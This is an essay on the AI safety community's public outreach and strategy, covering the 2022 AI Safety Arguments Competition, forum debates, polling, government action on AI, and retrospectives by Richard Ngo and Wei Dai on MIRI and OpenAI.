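Alignment researchers did some public outreach. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the work of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) as "research, education, and conferences". Yudkowsky also wrote a popular series of essays on rationality, but one forum critic complained that he had used such writing mainly to recruit brilliant mathematicians. The critic estimated that the essays ran to about 1,700 pages, of which perhaps ten contained what a reader would need to pass on to a friend.

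People inside the community disagreed about how strong the norm was. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, a researcher who had left MIRI in about 2017 wrote on LessWrong that it felt "fraught to even suggest" working with outsiders on the risk. The researcher had found that Uber drivers and random academics easily grasped the argument that something smarter than us could outsmart us. One of the people who ran the forum flatly disagreed, saying that members suggested such cooperation all the time. This person thought the community had more often trusted outsiders too much, as with OpenAI and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, a major donor, turned out to be a fraudster. Another participant worried that people who accept the simple argument but miss its complications may make matters worse while trying to help.

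Ras1513 blamed condescension. Ras1513 argued that forum writers refuse to use the killer machines of the *Terminator* films because they know these are a poor model of the danger. They try to simplify the real argument instead, but produce a 5,000-word post that takes years of background knowledge to read. Yet most people already think building a godlike AI is a bad idea, Ras1513 wrote, and the community could win by telling them that Skynet, the AI in those films, "is actually happening". Another commenter also thought ordinary people were open to the simple case, but considered it just as well that LessWrong's writers had not produced more popular material, because they would be tempted to weaken the message by adding exotic theories of decision-making and consciousness.

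### The 2022 arguments competition

The best record of how these norms worked is the AI Safety Arguments Competition, which began in spring 2022, about seven months before ChatGPT. It offered $20,000, to be split among roughly 20 to 40 winners, for short arguments that AI safety matters, written as paragraphs or as "one-liners" of at most 25 words. The organisers wanted material for policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. They ruled out misleading arguments and promised to test the entries on each audience. Ras1513 would later ask for something similar, but the contest did not include the general public among its audiences.

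One of the first responses on LessWrong called the contest "epistemically absolutely awful". The critic objected that it paid for arguments designed to convince rather than to be true, for only one side of the question, and for one-liners. A defender answered that posting the contest was rational if the world was literally ending and persuasion might help to save it. The critic had never asked for the contest to be removed, but wanted to keep "enough mild stigma" that people would run such contests only when they were clearly worthwhile.

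Others suggested changes to the contest. One proposal was to give half the money to arguments against worrying about AI, but somebody objected that this meant paying to build rhetorical tools for the other side. Another was to measure understanding instead of agreement, by checking whether people who had heard an argument could answer questions as someone worried about AI would. That would have kept most of the contest's practical value while addressing the complaint about truth.

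The moderators had first put the announcement on LessWrong's front page. After the complaint they moved it to the author's personal blog on the site, because front-page posts are supposed to "explain not persuade", and that rule applied to persuasion whatever its purpose. One moderator admitted approving the post without much thought and said that prizes were an awkward case because they deserved to be seen. The announcement stayed on the site, but the move made it less visible, and the contest needed entrants.

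The Center for AI Safety published the results in August 2022. It had received more than 800 entries, many taken from existing work, and 29 volunteers helped select the best tenth. In its post, the Center advised anyone who wanted to use the arguments in public outreach to get in touch first. It also announced another $20,000 in prizes, $2,000 per winner, for longer explanations that somebody who had never read LessWrong could follow. A reader pointed out that an excellent piece might take over 100 hours, so the prize would pay less than $20 an hour.

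A year later, one of the organisers told Ras1513's readers that the competition had been less useful than hoped. The organiser said nearly all the entries were "not very good", though some ideas and anecdotes had been used. A prizewinner had not noticed policymakers, or even many people on Twitter, using language like the winning entries. The organiser also said the team had never intended to use the contest for direct outreach. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which the team gave outreach to the three audiences as the goal and promised to use the arguments in "various outreach projects". By August 2022 the stated aim had already narrowed to collecting points "to riff on in other work". Weak entries, the criticism, or both may explain the change.

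The organiser thought the forum's norms were fair for research but said they had had "a chilling effect" on would-be campaigners, whose work many LessWrong users had since come to see as necessary. The contest drew more than 800 entries, so the dispute did not scare everyone away, though the prize money probably helped. The organisers were not deterred and offered a second $20,000 within months. Any deterrent effect would have been on people without an organisation or a budget, who could see how the forum had received the contest and decide not to post their own ideas, but there is no way to count how many did so.

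## How the answers compare with what happened later

One reply to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* opened with "I reject the premise". Its writer thought public communication had gone "pretty dang well" since ChatGPT's release. CAIS had signed up credible names, newspapers across the West had published sympathetic articles, polls suggested that ordinary people were receptive, and the British government was spending millions on AI safety. The writer credited twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists. In the writer's view, only people who agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity needs strict international treaties to survive could call it an utter failure, and they were a minority of the community.

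The writer added that all this had happened despite the "public relations catastrophe" of FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Another participant doubted that FTX had done much damage, since the people answering those polls wouldn't know or care that its founder had supported research on AI risk. The first writer agreed about the public, but said that journalists and officials who dealt with alignment did know, and that opponents kept bringing it up, along with details such as FTX's large stake in Anthropic. The writer thought the scandal had seriously hurt insiders' opinion of the community's most powerful advocates, but had left those advocates enough credibility to work with.

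The two were talking about different audiences, so both may be right. FTX may have done little harm to public messaging but more to people working in think tanks and government, who depend on their reputation among colleagues.

### Polls, Britain and Congress

The claim about polls has held up. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was still about half in 2025. In 2026, AP-NORC published its poll finding under the title *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

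It is harder to credit the community's messaging for this. Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT appeared, then levelled off even as campaigners gained staff and attention. That looks more like a reaction to the product than to anyone's arguments. People can also think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot*, a self-described sceptic doubted that the safety movement had brought the idea of dangerous superintelligence into the mainstream, since *2001*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* had done so decades before. But those films were just as famous in 2021, when few politicians were discussing the subject, so they don't explain the timing either.

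Another participant in the thread called the British money "far and away the biggest win to date". The taskforce it funded became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and it still tests leading models. Britain also hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm.

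The community's contribution is easier to see in the taskforce's staffing. Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind, went on to lead the institute's research. Whatever persuaded ministers to set up the taskforce, they could quickly find people who had thought about the problem for years. In this respect the community was better prepared than Ras1513 believed, though these people had trained as researchers and nobody had planned for them to work for a government.

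One forecast in the thread did badly. A commenter thought that some candidate in the 2024 American presidential election would "almost certainly" seize on AI, and that it might become a central issue. AI never became a central issue. The clearest promise was the Republican platform's pledge to repeal President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which, among other things, made companies report safety tests of their largest models to the government. Another commenter had warned that a candidate might adopt an AI promise because it polled well and then forget it. Donald Trump kept the pledge to repeal the order on his first day in office, but this removed rules instead of adding them.

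The same forecaster had seen "enormous untapped potential" in a populist movement against AI, but warned that a small, powerful elite could defeat or ignore millions of supporters. So far, the warning has proved right in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

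The executive branch has moved faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the United States now licenses such models in practice.

These bills are the kind of "huge asks" whose absence Shah regretted, and they arrived more than three years after the surge of interest. But Congress hasn't passed them even though most of the public is uneasy about AI, so a proposal prepared in advance might not have had the votes to become law in 2023 either.

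The community can't take credit for all the regulation that followed. In a forum exchange, one writer pointed out that the European Union had drawn up its AI Act before most people had heard of existential risk from AI, and concluded that governments were keen to regulate anyway. But the writer thought the community had influenced parts of Biden's order, and that without it the administration would have produced something closer to its earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with matters such as discrimination and privacy. If that is right, the community's people in Washington influenced the content of the government's action more than the decision to act.

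### Too gloomy about governments

In November 2023 a LessWrong user who worked at OpenAI, almost certainly Richard Ngo, wrote that "doomers" had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT". The podcast Manifold introduces Ngo as a former member of OpenAI's governance team. He thought the doomers had trusted their own theories too much, especially the theory of a fast takeoff, and said that he and others had told them so beforehand.

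Ngo also thought the people in Washington had been too slow and cautious about widening the Overton window after ChatGPT came out. He wanted at least one person with solid Washington credentials to say publicly, "I am seriously worried about AI takeover." But he thought forum readers underrated these people, who could not talk about their part in successes such as executive orders.

Part of Ngo's comment supports the community's defence. He argued that people take AI risk seriously roughly in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of AI that matches humans in general ability. Few officials took that prospect seriously before ChatGPT, so the wave of interest in regulation probably couldn't have come sooner. This is a good reason not to campaign in 2015, though Ras1513 had never asked for that.

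Someone who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 replied to Ngo, conceding that events had alarmed far more people than expected and that Yudkowsky's rhetoric had deserved less trust. But the person still objected that effective altruists had seemed keen to get into positions of power without being clear, even to themselves, that they had no policies to carry out once there. This objection, from someone who had watched those careers being built, is similar to Shah's regret.

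A different forum writer attributed the pessimism to a general habit among forecasters, who often assume that people will fail to act on a disaster they can see coming. In fact, societies tend to react strongly once a threat looks real, and the writer had suggested in 2020 that this might happen with AI. Planners who expected inaction had no reason to prepare for a strong public reaction.

The campaign group ControlAI, founded in 2023, provides some evidence of what direct work with legislators can achieve. It briefed British parliamentarians one after another and asked them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 had done so, the Guardian reported. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law, but a small organisation gathered this support in about two years, which suggests that a shortage of willing legislators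 was not the main obstacle by then. This is weaker evidence about 2015, when the same staff could not have pointed to ChatGPT.

### What if the message did the damage?

Ras1513 assumed that more persuasion would have helped. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Palladium, argues nearly the opposite. It extends the complaint that alarm about AI led people to found OpenAI by contending that campaigners are now also persuading Western governments that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful.

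The danger is real, because a government that believes in superintelligence may restrict it or may try to get it first. But *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* overlooks part of the campaigners' message. They also tell officials that nobody knows how to control such a system, and how officials respond depends on whether they take in that warning. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader wondered why it had so little to say about safety research. Another noted that its writers were much closer to the community than they might appear.

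Ngo, an insider, reached a similar conclusion. His 2026 retrospective, *What just happened?*, traced part of ChatGPT's history to alignment research. Some of the researchers who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model towards answers they would rate highly, saw it as a step towards alignment. In 2021 OpenAI was building WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. OpenAI researcher John Schulman argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several people who cared about alignment joined the project. Ngo says that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and that someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

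Christiano, who had worked on the feedback method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good conversation. Ngo finds this hard to believe. He cites OpenAI's report that its raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. He also points to Microsoft's unruly Bing chatbot, which he says was not trained with human feedback.

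Some members of the alignment community, broadly defined, helped to create the moment that Ras1513 thought had caught it unprepared. Working at OpenAI did little to prepare them for the public attention, since the company released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to be so successful.

In his retrospective, Ngo also explains the silence in a way that hardly anyone did in 2023. Before ChatGPT, he writes, the community had very little public discussion of whether to criticise the AI companies. While writing, he looked up an old post by Adam Shimi on that subject and was horrified to be reminded that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid that the community would alienate OpenAI. Any serious plan to regulate the companies would have meant preparing to oppose friends, housemates and employers. One man's memory of one vote can't show how common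 this fear was, but his account is more credible because it embarrasses him.

Some readers thought Ngo was too harsh. One suggested that making AI more capable had been much easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to powerful AI will always tempt somebody to race towards it. If so, it isn't clear that a better route existed. In another forum argument, a defender of the companies told a campaigner that their chief executives had made the campaigner's job far easier by admitting the danger in public. The CAIS statement supports this, since much of its force came from the chief executives' signatures, though it is odd that the warning needed endorsement from the people building the dangerous technology.

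Ngo's view of government has also changed. By 2026 he thought that trying to convince the American government to take powerful AI much more seriously was one of the strategies likely to repeat old mistakes. This doesn't necessarily contradict his 2023 comment. Governments did turn out to be willing to act, but he now doubts that they will act well. He is more excited about the movement to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the community, because it has shown courage, but he thinks it can't reliably tell which measures would give someone dictatorial power. A forum critic replied that alerting the government was one of the few ways to restrain companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI, that had never shared the community's caution.

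### Wei Dai and the wrong plan

Wei Dai, an early designer of digital money who has written on LessWrong since its first years, thinks the error came earlier. In late 2025 he said early AI safety people had made a "clear mistake" by not stressing enough that alignment might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause in AI development. Some of them later favoured a pause, but he thought that because they never publicly examined their first mistake, they would be partly responsible when others repeated it.

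He thought this could happen again as people started to organise around other dangers of AI. He suspected that one or more of these dangers would also need a pause, perhaps of several decades. Treating AI systems decently may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for centuries. The economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. Defending people against AI-powered manipulation may first require an account of how philosophical reasoning works. If a movement forms around solving such problems quickly, its members' jobs and status will depend on having solutions, and they will find it harder to call for a pause.

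One commenter answered that no pause of useful length was going to happen, and claimed to have thought so since the early 1990s. Another suspected that some of these problems were so old that even a few more decades would make no difference. Neither objection supports the early strategy of solving alignment in time, because that plan was also hopeless if alignment needs a long pause and such a pause is impossible.

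Dai also criticised what he called Yudkowsky's "founder effects" on the field. One was the plan to race to build a friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one, and another was the belief that alignment researchers could settle the necessary philosophical questions along the way. Dai says he argued against the race from the beginning, but perhaps not hard enough, because the community had taken his work on decision theory seriously and he had benefited from that. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky is now trying hard to undo it. Someone replied that building a friendly AI first is still necessary, and that people can do so while also trying to ban unfriendly ones. This is possible in principle, but it is awkward to ask a government to ban a technology while hurrying to build it.

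When Ngo published the first part of his retrospective in 2026, Dai objected that it gave too little weight to "humans being really bad at strategy and philosophy in general", and to MIRI being bad at them in particular. Ngo had faulted the funder Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI so little money. Dai answered that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for MIRI's plan to build its own self-improving AI, with a team that might have included only one philosopher.

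Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. He argued that the plan "failed gracefully" anyway, because MIRI meant to begin by developing a theory of how intelligent agents reason, and trying would do little harm if it never found one. He also complained that Dai's scepticism was so general that it was hard to tell which of Ngo's points it affected. Dai answered that MIRI had stated the plan in about 2013 and had not clearly withdrawn it for years. He added that a former MIRI researcher had told him, some time after 2016, that the institute was recruiting for a serious push to build general AI. Ngo later wrote, in the second part of his retrospective, that MIRI had tried to justify building such an AI itself, and he referred readers to Dai's comment for details.

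Dai seems to have been more accurate than Ngo about MIRI. Ngo's point about graceful failure still matters, because failing to develop a theory does much less damage than successfully selling a product. But his point applies only to the early stage of the plan. If the theory had succeeded, a handful of people would have gone on to build the most powerful machine in history, relying on their own judgement of what was good for everyone else.

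Dai's complaint differs from the one in the 2023 thread. Ras1513 thought the community understood the danger but had not prepared a way to tell people about it. Dai thinks the community's understanding was faulty, in which case better publicity would have spread the mistake. Publicists in 2012 would have had to explain that the answer to dangerous AI was for the right people to build it first, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders later told themselves about Google. The best-known request in the spring of 2023 was for a six-month pause. If early researchers had taken seriously the possibility that alignment would need decades, they would have had a reason to work out in advance how governments might halt AI development and for how long.
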